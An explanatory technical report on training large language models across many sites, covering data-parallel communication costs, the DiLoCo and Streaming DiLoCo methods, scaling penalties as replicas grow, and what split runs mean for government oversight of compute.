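# Training large AI models across many sites and borders

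## Why large models are trained in one place, and what splitting a run would change

A large language model is a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by having it predict text, measuring the error, and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to reduce that error. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of data one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This stage usually requires the most communication between chips. It occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and developers have usually kept those chips together. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on up to about 16,000 NVIDIA H100 chips in a single data center building, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

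The chips that train a large model are kept together because they must exchange data constantly, and short, fast cables make that easier. Since 2023, researchers have found ways to train models with much less data passing between chips. Large companies now train single models across several data centers, and startups have trained smaller ones on chips in different continents, over ordinary internet connections. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, presents this as a way for Europe to combine clusters that are individually too small for the most advanced models. It worries people who want governments to oversee such models, because a split run could be harder to find than one in a single enormous building.

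### One training step

Training proceeds in steps, and Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an online manual for training on many chips, divides each step into three parts. In the forward pass, the model takes in a batch of text and predicts its tokens. In the backward pass, the chips compare those predictions with the real text and calculate how a small change to each parameter would alter the error. These numbers make up the gradient. The update then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Recent models use batches of roughly 4 to 60 million tokens. Each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so the steps can't run in parallel.

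Within a step, though, chips can share the work. The simplest way is data parallelism, in which every replica holds a full copy of the model and processes a different slice of the batch. The replicas then average their gradients, and each uses the average to update its own copy. Google's *Scale JAX training across multiple GPUs* explains that the copies stay identical because the same gradients are applied to the same parameters. Without the averaging, each replica would drift toward a different model.

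Averaging gradients makes it hard to train replicas far apart. A gradient has one number for each parameter, so it is as large as the model. Each replica must send its full gradient at every step, even if it has processed only a few thousand tokens.

Data parallelism also requires each replica to hold the whole model in memory. Hugging Face estimates that a 405-billion-parameter model needs about 6,480 gigabytes for its parameters, gradients and the optimizer's running records. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a single replica needs at least 81 of them just to store this data, with fast links between them.

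Developers get around the memory limit by dividing the model. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the machine with the next ones. The later machines stand idle until the first results reach them, but developers can shorten the wait by cutting the batch into small pieces and feeding them through in succession. Tensor parallelism splits the individual matrix multiplications inside a layer. According to *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, by the research group Epoch AI, data parallelism needs one exchange per step, pipeline parallelism needs one at every boundary between machines, and tensor parallelism needs one after every one or two multiplications. Developers therefore confine tensor parallelism to the fastest links.

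Large runs combine all of these methods. In the main stage of the Llama run on 16,384 chips, Meta spread each copy of the model over 128 chips, using 8-way tensor parallelism and 16 pipeline stages, and ran 128 copies. Its engineers kept tensor parallelism inside single servers and used data parallelism across the longest network paths in the building, because data parallelism tolerates delay best. For the same reason, anyone splitting a run across distant sites would naturally start by dividing the copies among them.

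### The arithmetic of a slow connection

Two quantities decide whether a split run is practical: how much computing it needs and how much data it must move. For the computing there is a standard estimate, from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Processing one token in the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so for a model with N parameters and D training tokens the total is

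C ≈ 6ND

in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers. Llama 3 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, comes to 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

How fast data moves depends on bandwidth, the amount a link carries per second, and latency, the delay before even a tiny message arrives. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Epoch AI, 2025) calculates how badly a household connection would perform. Its example is training DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with plain data parallelism.

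According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and for most of the run its batches held 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens each. That is some 63 million tokens per batch, and hence about 235,000 updates. Suppose each number in the gradient takes up 32 bits. Each participant has to send its gradient and receive the average back, so one update moves

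2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ≈ 43 trillion bits.

A typical home connection uploads about 60 million bits per second (60 Mbps). At that speed, uploading one update would take roughly 8 days, and uploading 235,000 of them would take about 5,000 years.

DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips processed a trillion tokens in 3.7 days, or one update every 20 seconds. For each update, chips of the same combined speed on home connections would compute for 20 seconds and then wait for more than a week. Their compute utilization, the share of time they spend training, would be about 0.003 percent.

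Inside their data centers, Meta and DeepSeek both connected their servers at 400 billion bits per second (400 Gbps), nearly 7,000 times the speed of the home connection. Chips within one DeepSeek server exchanged data about three times faster than that. One 400 Gbps link would carry the 43 trillion bits in under two minutes. A real cluster would take much less time because it spreads the model over many chips, and each chip sends only its own part over its own link.

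DeepSeek-V3 is also awkward to split because its mixture-of-experts design reduces computation but not communication, a difference the 5,000-year figure does not show. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters to process each token, in this case 37 billion of 671 billion. The formula for computation uses the smaller number and gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the total for Llama 3 70B. But a full gradient exchange covers all 671 billion parameters, nearly ten times as many as Llama's.

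*How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the 2025 guide *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, gives a general rule for when chips begin to spend more time waiting than computing. To stay busy, a chip must process more tokens in each step than its speed in operations per second divided by its bandwidth in bytes per second. For one of Google's chips on the fast links inside its own cluster, the guide puts this minimum at 2,550 tokens, or fewer if the chip uses several links at once. On a 60 Mbps line, the minimum for the same chip would be about 60 million tokens, so a single chip would have to process as much text between exchanges as DeepSeek's entire cluster did. The minimum doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model increases computing and communication in the same proportion, at least for conventional models that use all their parameters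 on every token.

Training with bigger batches takes fewer updates, so sites exchange data less often, but this helps only up to a point. Beyond a certain batch size, the gradient is already accurate, and adding more text uses computation for less and less improvement. A smaller model would shorten each exchange, but Epoch AI calculates that at 60 Mbps a model could have only about 600 million parameters if each exchange is to finish within ten minutes.

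Latency is a separate problem, because buying more bandwidth does not reduce it. Epoch AI's study of data movement gives a formula for the largest model that tensor parallelism could train in three months if bandwidth were unlimited. With a delay of 9 microseconds per exchange, 120 layers and batches of 4 million tokens, the limit is about 400 trillion parameters, far above anything in use. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to cross 1,000 kilometers of optical fiber, and with that delay the limit drops to around 650 billion. Tensor parallelism will therefore stay inside a single building. Delay slows data parallelism much less, because it needs only one exchange per step, but the volume of data in that exchange is a problem.

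The assumption that replicas must average at every step has changed since 2023. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which a batch takes 4 seconds to process and an exchange takes 60, so chips train for only 6.25 percent of the time. With a method such as DiLoCo, which lets replicas work alone for up to 500 steps before they merge, the figure rises above 97 percent. This alone would not make the DeepSeek example practical, because a five-hundredth of 5,000 years is still ten years of waiting. A run of that size over home connections would also need smaller messages, while sites with business-grade fiber would have much shorter delays to begin with.

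### One director or many contributors

Two different groups want to use these methods, and writers often use the words "distributed" and "decentralized" for both. Kryś and colleagues propose calling a run distributed when one organization directs it over several distant pools of chips, and decentralized when a community contributes the chips and no central body coordinates them. By these definitions, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was a distributed run because the company trained it across multiple data centers. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet with chips from many contributors, counts as decentralized. Not everyone uses the terms this way. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* is about large companies linking their own giant data centers, which is distributed training under these definitions.

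Companies and decentralized projects also split runs for different reasons. Companies do it mainly because of electricity. Kryś and colleagues put the largest runs of 2025 well above 100 megawatts, which is what about 80,000 households use, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much. The decentralized projects want models that do not depend on a few corporations, and they hope to gather enough scattered hardware to build them.

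Kryś and colleagues observed in 2025 that no training protocol had become fully decentralized, so the strict definition of decentralized training may not describe any existing system. A single server may still merge the updates, or an organization may assign the work and monitor the machines. INTELLECT-1 was partly decentralized, because independent parties supplied chips for a run that one company organized. A run can also be mixed if a single developer rents its chips from several unrelated cloud providers. Asking whether a run is decentralized is therefore less useful than asking who owns the chips, who decides what they do, and who could stop them.

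### What splitting would hide

It is now clear that distant sites can train a model together. It is not yet clear whether anyone could pretrain a frontier model, one that uses about as much computation as the largest runs of its time, across so many small sites or countries that no single jurisdiction would recognize that it was hosting such a run. The answer depends on what a government might notice: a large site, the total computing power that one developer controls, or the finished model. Splitting the run directly eliminates only the large site.

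Discussions of AI governance have focused mostly on training sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that proposals for governing AI through its hardware often assume that frontier training needs large, detectable clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls physical detectability the founding premise of this approach and warns that it could erode within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling.

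Even when a run is split, each site may still be large. Epoch AI has sketched a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times larger than the biggest to date when it wrote, which would take 10 gigawatts and about 3.7 million chips for 100 days. If that run were split evenly across a hundred sites, each would still draw 100 megawatts. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, a 2025 article in Transformer, argues that each data center in a split frontier run would be too big to keep secret, and so would the construction work for the fiber between them. This argument is strong for a run split across ten or a hundred sites, but weaker for one split across thousands of sites using existing connections, though such a run might not be able to reach the frontier at all.

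Splitting a training run does not reduce the total computing power it needs, and somebody still has to buy or rent all the chips. Under the estimate C ≈ 6ND, the number of operations depends only on the size of the model and the amount of text, so it is the same in one building or in fifty. If splitting makes training less efficient, the run needs more. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele likewise note that distributed training pools the chips Europe has but does not add any.

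Splitting a run can make its total compute harder to add up, though. Kryś and colleagues describe "compute structuring", in which a developer divides one run among several cloud providers so that each handles less compute than the threshold at which legal duties begin. The name comes from the practice of breaking up bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. A provider might notice that a customer's machines keep exchanging large volumes of data with outside addresses, but it would not know what runs at the other end unless the providers shared information. This traffic is harder to notice when the exchanges are infrequent, and in INTELLECT-1 the machines synchronized only about every 38 minutes. Decentralized runs pose a different problem, because the total may be large without any one developer controlling it.

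The finished model is the same wherever its developer trained it. Once the developer sells access or publishes the parameters, anyone can test the model's capabilities, so a frontier model would be hard to pass off as a modest one. But a developer can keep a model to itself, at least for a while, and a government that first learns of a training run from the finished model is too late to inspect or stop the training.

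## DiLoCo: training copies of a model that rarely communicate

In November 2023 a team at Google DeepMind published *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023). Its method, Distributed Low-Communication training, has copies of a model train separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges. Most of the method's parts were already known, but it was new for the copies to go so long without communicating and still produce one good language model.

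### From averaging to DiLoCo

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 2010, when researchers were already averaging the parameters of models trained on separate machines. Its simplest form is local SGD. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard name for ordinary training steps on random batches. In local SGD, each replica takes H of these steps by itself, and then all replicas replace their parameters with the average. With H = 1, this is ordinary data parallelism. At the other extreme, the replicas average only once, when they have all finished training.

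It isn't obvious that averaging helps. Several models that have wandered off in different directions might have an average no better than any one of them. Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved that it does help for a simple class of problems, those in which the error forms a smooth bowl with one lowest point. There, M replicas make progress about M times as fast as one, just as they would if they averaged at every step. The result holds only while H stays below a limit that grows in proportion to

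√(T / (M × b))

where T is the number of steps in the run and b is the batch size of each replica. A run four times as long can double the interval between averages, and a run with four times as many replicas has to halve it. Drift causes the limit: in Stich's proof, the bound on how far a replica strays from the average rises in proportion to H.

The proof was only a guide, because neural networks do not have bowl-shaped errors. Google researchers had meanwhile used the same procedure in federated learning, which trains a model on many phones without collecting their users' data. But most of the earlier work that Douillard and colleagues review merged the replicas at least every 20 steps, which is too often for a slow connection. A large 2021 study of image models found that quality suffered with 16 or more replicas and concluded that local SGD had trouble at scale.

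### The algorithm

DiLoCo has two optimizers, one inside the other. At the start of outer step t, each of the M replicas copies the shared parameters θ(t−1). Replica i then takes H inner steps on its own share of the data. It uses AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of its square and uses them to set the size of that parameter's next move. After H steps the replica has arrived at new parameters θᵢ(t). The difference is its pseudo-gradient:

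Δᵢ(t) = θ(t−1) − θᵢ(t)

The replicas then exchange these differences and average them:

Δ(t) = (1/M) × [Δ₁(t) + Δ₂(t) + … + Δ_M(t)]

This exchange is the only communication between sites. The outer optimizer now treats Δ(t) as if it were a gradient and updates the shared model. DiLoCo's outer optimizer uses Nesterov momentum, which Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients*, write as

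u(t) = β × u(t−1) + Δ(t)

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − α × [β × u(t) + Δ(t)]

Here u is a running record of past pseudo-gradients, which starts at zero. The number β sets how slowly old entries fade, and α is the outer learning rate. Douillard and colleagues chose β = 0.9 and α = 0.7. If β is 0 and α is 1, past pseudo-gradients have no effect and the formula sets the shared model to the average of the replicas, which is local SGD.

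Sites do not exchange AdamW's running averages. The DeepMind team tried sharing them, which tripled the data in each exchange but hardly improved the model. The method also doesn't need a central server, because every replica receives the same Δ(t) and can compute the same outer step. Implementations typically store the outer momentum on each replica, according to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025).

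### Why momentum beats plain averaging

Douillard and colleagues tried several outer optimizers, and plain averaging did poorly. With their settings, momentum amplifies movements that repeat from round to round and barely changes the length of those that reverse. If the averaged pseudo-gradient Δ is the same in every round, the first outer step is 1.33 times as long as Δ, and the steps lengthen until each is α / (1 − β) = 7 times as long. If Δ instead flips its sign every round, the steps settle at about the length of Δ.

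Long outer steps are useful because communication is scarce. In *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*, Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025) proved that for bowl-shaped problems, apart from the effects of random noise, local SGD's error falls in inverse proportion to the number of communication rounds, or to the square of that number with Nesterov momentum in the outer step. When they trained language models of 150 million to 1 billion parameters, momentum consistently beat plain averaging.

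A second explanation is that the error surface is steeper in some directions than in others. A replica gets most of the way down the steep directions within one round, but hundreds of inner steps barely move it along the shallowest ones. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (Agarwala, 2026) shows that outer momentum speeds up progress in the shallow directions. Ordinary momentum also slows progress in the directions where the inner steps had already done well, but Nesterov momentum largely avoids this if the outer learning rate is right. The analysis covers linear regression with a fixed error surface, so the explanation is plausible but unproven for language models.

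Neither explanation depends on having several sites. *SNOO* (Kallusky, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, applied the same outer step to a single replica in one data center. In large-scale runs of up to 10²³ FLOP, ordinary AdamW needed 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation to reach the same loss. Of the replica counts tested, DiLoCo did best with one.

Outer momentum matters for every comparison between DiLoCo and ordinary training. If DiLoCo matches a synchronous run that has no outer momentum, a gain from momentum may be offsetting a loss from infrequent merging. A company with all its chips in one building could add outer momentum to synchronous training and get the gain without the loss. This is consistent with Agarwala's theory, in which splitting the work among more replicas adds noise if the total batch size and learning rates stay the same.

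Momentum can also make training unstable. The pseudo-gradients are noisy, and the outer step carries that noise into the next round. Sharma and colleagues show that a model's error can shrink on average while its fluctuations grow without limit. Averaging over more replicas reduces the noise, but the number needed for stability can grow exponentially with H. They derived these results for a simplified problem and checked the trends on networks of up to a billion parameters. Changing H or the number of sites will probably require retuning the outer settings, which developers still choose largely by trial and error.

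### The 2023 experiments

The first DiLoCo models were small, with 60, 150 and 400 million parameters. Douillard and colleagues trained them on C4, a public collection of web text, using machines with 16 A100 chips each, not necessarily in the same region. In the main experiment, they trained a 150-million-parameter model conventionally for 24,000 steps, then made 8 copies and trained each for another 64,000 steps, merging them every 500 steps, for a total of 128 exchanges.

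The DiLoCo paper measured quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model's prediction is spread across at each point, so lower is better. All four runs below started from the same model, already trained for 24,000 steps. The first is the ordinary run, with no extra computation.

| Training after the shared start | Exchanges between sites | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
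| Standard batch, one replica | none | 1× | 16.23 |
| Batch 8 times larger, data parallelism | every step | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 replicas | every 500 steps | 1× | 15.02 |
| Standard batch, 8 times as many steps | none | 8× | 14.72 |

The last three rows used the same amount of computation. DiLoCo reached a slightly lower loss than data parallelism (2.71 against 2.73) with a five-hundredth of the communication, although the data-parallel run had no outer momentum. The bottom row shows that taking more steps on one replica produces a better model from the same computation, but this takes longer. Like training with large batches, DiLoCo saves time but uses computation less efficiently.

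The interval of 500 steps was a compromise between model quality and communication. The team tried values of H from 50 to 2,000. More frequent merging gave better models, but reducing H below 500 brought little further benefit. At H = 1,000, perplexity was only 2.9 percent higher than at H = 50, with a twentieth of the communication. Starting DiLoCo from random parameters, instead of first training conventionally for 24,000 steps, raised perplexity by about 0.1 points.

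Several other tests simulated problems that arise when training is spread across sites. In one, the team sorted the training text into clusters of similar documents and gave each replica a different cluster. The replicas learned more slowly at first than when the team split the text at random, but the final perplexity was slightly lower, at 15.02 against 15.08, even though one would expect replicas trained on different kinds of text to diverge and merge badly.

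The team also blocked some of the exchanges. A replica whose pseudo-gradient was blocked kept training from its own parameters and tried again 500 steps later. Even when each replica missed half of its exchanges and the replicas held different data, final perplexity was only 2.1 percent worse, though it spiked occasionally during training. Changing the number of replicas mid-run also did little harm. A run that went from 4 replicas to 8 finished about level with one that went from 8 to 4, because the result depended on the total computation.

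These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to train on borrowed or unreliable machines, but they concern how the model learns, not the network software. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues point out that the standard routines for averaging across machines run only as fast as the slowest link, and that a single failed link can abort the whole exchange. The 2023 version of DiLoCo also assumed that all replicas run at the same speed. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) later relaxed this requirement.

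Going from 8 to 64 replicas improved perplexity only slightly, from 15.02 to 14.96, while using eight times as much data and computation. The largest model tested was about a thousandth of the size of the leading models of 2023. The team guessed that averaging would harm bigger models less, but had not tested this.

### Streaming DiLoCo: smaller and steadier exchanges

DiLoCo cuts the total data sent between sites over a training run, but it does much less to reduce peak bandwidth, the speed the line must reach during an exchange. The line carries nothing for hundreds of steps, then every replica has to send as many numbers as the model has parameters, all at once, while its chips sit idle. A site that wants to keep this interruption short still has to pay for a fast line that goes unused most of the time.

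Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, dealt with this in three ways.

Streaming DiLoCo first divides the model into fragments of three layers and synchronizes them in turn. Each fragment still merges every H steps, but at different times from the others. With H = 100 and two fragments, one merges at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Total traffic stays the same, but peak traffic is divided by the number of fragments. A 24-layer model has eight fragments, so its peak falls to an eighth.

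Their second change was to let the chips keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the merged fragment arrives a few steps later, the replica has already moved on, so it blends the two versions:

new fragment = a × (its own version) + (1 − a) × (merged version)

With a = 0 the replica would discard the steps it took while waiting, and with a = 1 it would ignore the other sites. A value of one half gives both equal weight. The merged version is slightly out of date by the time it arrives, but in tests on a 500-million-parameter model, a delay of up to 10 steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 percent. The team advises a limit of 5 steps because longer delays hardly improved chip utilization.

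Finally, the team used fewer bits for the values that replicas exchange. Each replica sends its pseudo-gradient at 4 bits per parameter, with one bit for the sign and three for the exponent, so it rounds every value to plus or minus a power of two. The receiving replica still adds the values up at 32 bits, and the team saw no loss of quality in models of up to a billion parameters. Replacing many of the values with zeros worked noticeably worse in these tests, though later projects made such sparse exchanges work.

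With all three changes, the team trained a billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens, using two replicas and H = 100. It reached a loss of 2.45, the same as data parallelism. The sites exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418, a 400-fold reduction. H accounts for a factor of 100 and the shorter numbers for a factor of 4. The team estimates that the run would take 8.75 hours on a 1 Gbps line, compared with 1,097 hours for data parallelism, and 6.75 hours on an infinitely fast connection. The largest model they trained, with 4 billion parameters, had a slightly higher loss than data parallelism, 2.26 against 2.25. Four replicas did a little worse than two.

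For larger models the team relied on a simulation. It gives the bandwidth between sites that would keep the chips busy 95 percent of the time, here for a model of 100 billion parameters with H = 100 and steps of 4.9 seconds:

| Method | Bandwidth needed (Gbps) |
|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 391 |
| DiLoCo | 49 |
| With fragments | 11 |
| With fragments and overlap | 5.2 |
| With fragments, overlap and 4-bit numbers | 1.1 |

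The second row shows why total data sent and peak bandwidth should be measured separately. DiLoCo exchanges data a hundredth as often as data parallelism but still needs an eighth of the bandwidth, because it sends the whole model in one burst while its chips wait. The simulation leaves out the network inside each site, so real figures would be somewhat worse.

### A worked example: 100 billion parameters on a 1 Gbps line

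Suppose two sites train a model of 100 billion parameters over a line that carries 1 Gbps in each direction, and that one training step takes 10 seconds. At 16 bits per parameter, a full exchange takes

(100 × 10⁹ × 16 bits) / (10⁹ bits per second) = 1,600 seconds

and at 4 bits it takes 400 seconds.

Under data parallelism, the sites would compute for 10 seconds and then wait for 1,600 seconds, even at 16 bits, so the chips would train for about 0.6 percent of the time. Under DiLoCo with H = 100, they train for 1,000 seconds between exchanges. If they stop during each exchange, they train for 38 percent of the time at 16 bits and 71 percent at 4 bits.

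If the sites keep training during an exchange, the 4-bit exchange causes no delay, because it takes 400 seconds and fits within the 1,000 seconds of training before the next one. The 16-bit exchange takes 1,600 seconds, so the chips could train for at most 62.5 percent of the time. Lengthening the interval to H = 500 would give the sites 5,000 seconds for each exchange, enough even at 16 bits, but the replicas would drift further apart between merges.

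Continuing to train during the exchange is not enough on its own, because a whole model would take 400 seconds to send and arrive 40 steps late, far beyond the recommended 5. Sending the model in fragments shortens the delay. The simulated 100-billion-parameter model has 36 fragments of about 2.8 billion parameters each. At 4 bits per parameter, a fragment takes 11 seconds to send, so it arrives during the second step after sending begins. A new fragment is due about every 28 seconds, which keeps the line busy 40 percent of the time. At 16 bits, each fragment would take 44 seconds, longer than the interval between them, so they would pile up.

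These bandwidth requirements depend on how long a training step takes. In the DeepMind simulation, the necessary bandwidth falls from 2.0 Gbps for a model with 1 billion parameters to 1.1 Gbps for one with 100 billion, because the larger model's steps are assumed to take 49 times as long, which leaves more time to send each fragment. A site that adds chips to shorten its steps therefore needs more bandwidth than a small, slow one.

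The team also simulated training DeepSeek-V3, which would need 5,000 years of uploads on a home connection with plain data parallelism. Two or more data centers could train it at close to full utilization over lines of about 4 Gbps, compared with 1,000 Gbps for data parallelism. Businesses can buy 4 Gbps lines, but most households can't. At 60 Mbps, one 4-bit exchange would take more than 12 hours, while 100 of DeepSeek's training steps take about 34 minutes.

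Memory also sets a minimum size for a site, because every replica has to hold the whole model. Besides the current parameters and AdamW's two records, a DiLoCo replica stores the last shared parameters and the outer momentum, which makes five numbers per parameter instead of three. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of the extra numbers in cheaper memory outside the chips and fetch them one fragment at a time. For a model with 100 billion parameters, this reduces the extra chip memory to about 20 gigabytes, but the current parameters and AdamW's records still take up 1,117 gigabytes. A site would need about 15 H100 chips just to store all this, and many more to train at a useful speed.

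## What is lost as the number of sites grows

In the 2023 DiLoCo experiments, eight replicas processed eight times as much text as one, so adding replicas also added computation. When total computation is fixed, dividing it among many sites usually gives a worse model than using it all at one site, and the gap grows with the number of replicas.

### The scaling-law study

Charles, Teston and colleagues at Google (2025) systematically measured what is lost as the number of replicas grows in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of nine sizes, from 35 million to 10 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that gives roughly the best model for a given amount of computation. They compared data parallelism with DiLoCo, using 1, 2, 4 and 8 DiLoCo replicas merged every 30 steps. All runs at a given model size used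 the same amount of text, and the replicas split each batch. Up to 2.4 billion parameters, the team searched for the best learning rates and batch size for every combination. For the two largest sizes, it predicted these settings from the smaller runs and used at most four replicas.

These are some of the final losses:

| Parameters | Data parallelism | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
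|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not tested |

With eight replicas, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9 percent higher than data parallelism's for the smallest model and 1.1 percent higher at 2.4 billion parameters. These differences matter because doubling the computation lowered loss by only about 3 percent. With one replica, DiLoCo had lower loss than data parallelism at every model size because of its outer momentum.

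The team summarized the tuned runs in one formula, for a model with N parameters and M replicas:

L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

Under this formula, each doubling of the number of replicas raises loss by 0.8 percent. The formula is only a rough summary, and three more flexible ones all predicted the results for 2.4-billion-parameter models at least slightly better. The team did not settle which form is right.

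The best total batch size grew roughly as N^0.47 × M^0.34, where N is the model size and M is the number of replicas. Going from one replica to eight therefore doubles the total batch but leaves each replica with a quarter of the single-replica batch. Data parallelism got worse quickly when the batch was too large, while DiLoCo was less affected. At large enough batches, DiLoCo beat data parallelism even with eight replicas. This helps developers who want to finish training sooner, since larger batches mean fewer sequential steps.

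The team also varied H, the number of inner steps between merges, from 1 to 300. Merging at every step gave the worst results. Above H = 1, loss rose with H, but more slowly for larger models. The best outer learning rate increased with both H and M but hardly depended on model size, so developers can tune it on a small model. Training on 4 or 16 times as much text, with up to four replicas, did not change the overall pattern.

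### Why replicas drift and what averaging wastes

Each replica's gradient combines a direction that would improve the model on any text with noise from the particular text in its batch. In data parallelism, the chips average away much of this noise before every step. In DiLoCo, each replica follows its own noise for H steps. For a simplified version with plain SGD, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues give a limit on how far apart this takes them:

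average squared distance between replicas ≤ 2 × η² × σ² × H

Here η is the inner learning rate and σ² measures the noise in the gradients. The distance itself should therefore grow with the square root of H. Their experiments with AdamW and a 1.5-billion-parameter model fit this well. The replicas' greatest average distance from their common center was 65.5 at H = 100, 148 at H = 500 and 204 at H = 1,000. Multiplying 65.5 by the square root of the increase in H gives 146 at H = 500 and 207 at H = 1,000.

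Averaging the replicas cancels much of the noise in their updates, but the computation used to follow that noise is still wasted. A replica that has drifted from the shared model also computes its next gradients with different weights, so those gradients are less useful for updating the shared model.

Besides drift, gradient noise is a problem. AdamW normalizes its steps by the size of recent gradients, so a noisier gradient makes each step noisier but not much longer. If 64 replicas divide a batch, the variance of each one's gradient is 64 times that of the whole batch's gradient. Most of each step is then noise, which largely cancels when the replicas average their steps, leaving only a short useful movement. A larger outer step can compensate, which may be why the best outer learning rate rises with the number of replicas.

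*How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) averaged a 178-million-parameter model's replicas after every step, which isolated the effect of dividing the batch because the replicas had no time to drift apart. With AdamW and 64 replicas, loss still rose from 2.880 to 3.157. It reached 3.208 when the replicas merged every 30 steps. The two setups used different outer optimizers, so the comparison is approximate, but most of the increase seems to come from dividing the batch. The noise that survived averaging was also concentrated where the loss surface curves sharply, which is where noise does the most harm. With 64 replicas, the surface curved at least 460 times as sharply in AdamW's noisiest directions as in random ones.

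### From higher loss to extra computation

Epoch AI restated the results of Charles and colleagues as a cost. On its reading, going from one replica to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computation, so a developer needs about 1.5 times as much to get the same model. If the cost is a power of the number of replicas, then

8^k = 1.5, so k = ln 1.5 / ln 8 ≈ 0.195

and M replicas need M^0.195 times the computation. For 10,000 replicas that comes to about 6.

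The fitted formula gives a similar but higher figure. At 20 tokens per parameter, the total computation for a model with N parameters is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². Using M replicas raises the loss by a factor of M^0.0116. To cancel that rise, the model must grow by a factor of M^(0.0116/0.0985), or M^0.118, which increases computation by the square of that factor, M^0.236. The increase in computation is 1.6 times for eight replicas and almost 9 times for 10,000.

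Both numbers are averages over models of very different sizes. Under the same conversion, the measured losses imply that eight replicas need about 2.3 times the computation at 35 million parameters, but only 1.35 times at 2.4 billion. Extrapolating to 10,000 replicas gives a multiplier of 37 for the smaller model and 4 for the larger.

The bigger weakness is how far the extrapolation goes, from 8 replicas to 10,000. Under a power law, every doubling raises loss by the same percentage, but the measured increases grew with each doubling. At 2.4 billion parameters, the three doublings from one replica to eight raised loss by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 percent. Belilovsky and colleagues trained a 512-million-parameter model with up to 96 replicas. With AdamW, the doublings from 8 to 64 replicas raised loss by 1.3, 2.2 and 3.4 percent.

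The results also allow a direct check of the multiplier. The 512-million-parameter model trained with 64 replicas ended at a loss of 2.881. The 178-million-parameter model trained with ordinary data parallelism reached 2.880 with about an eighth of the computation. Training with 64 replicas therefore took about 8 times as much computation to reach nearly the same loss, while M^0.195, with M as the number of replicas, predicts 2.25 times as much.

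The model was small, and its fixed batch of 2 million tokens left each of the 64 replicas about 33,000 tokens per step. Frontier runs use much larger batches, but even DeepSeek-V3's batch of 15,360 sequences would give each of 10,000 replicas only one or two. So 6 looks too low as an estimate for DiLoCo with AdamW at 10,000 replicas, and nobody has tested close to that many replicas.

### Whether larger models suffer less

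Charles and colleagues found that the penalty shrank steadily as models grew, at every replica count they tuned. If that continued, a very large model might lose almost nothing. Google's later Decoupled DiLoCo runs with eight replicas also nearly matched ordinary training.

A plausible reason the penalty shrinks in larger models is that they train best with larger batches. Each replica's share of the batch grows too, which makes its gradients less noisy. Under the fitted law, the best batch for a 2.4-billion-parameter model is about seven times that for a 35-million-parameter one. Belilovsky and colleagues also saw a smaller penalty at 512 million parameters than at 178 million, but they had made the batch four times larger, so their result can't separate the effect of model size from that of batch size.

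The trend may not continue, however. Charles and colleagues fitted separate curves for data parallelism and for four replicas. The curves cross at about 4 billion parameters, so four replicas should have had the lower loss beyond that size. Instead, their loss was about 0.3 percent higher at 4 and 10 billion parameters, as it had been at 2.4 billion. The settings for the two largest models were predictions, so better tuning might have closed the gap.

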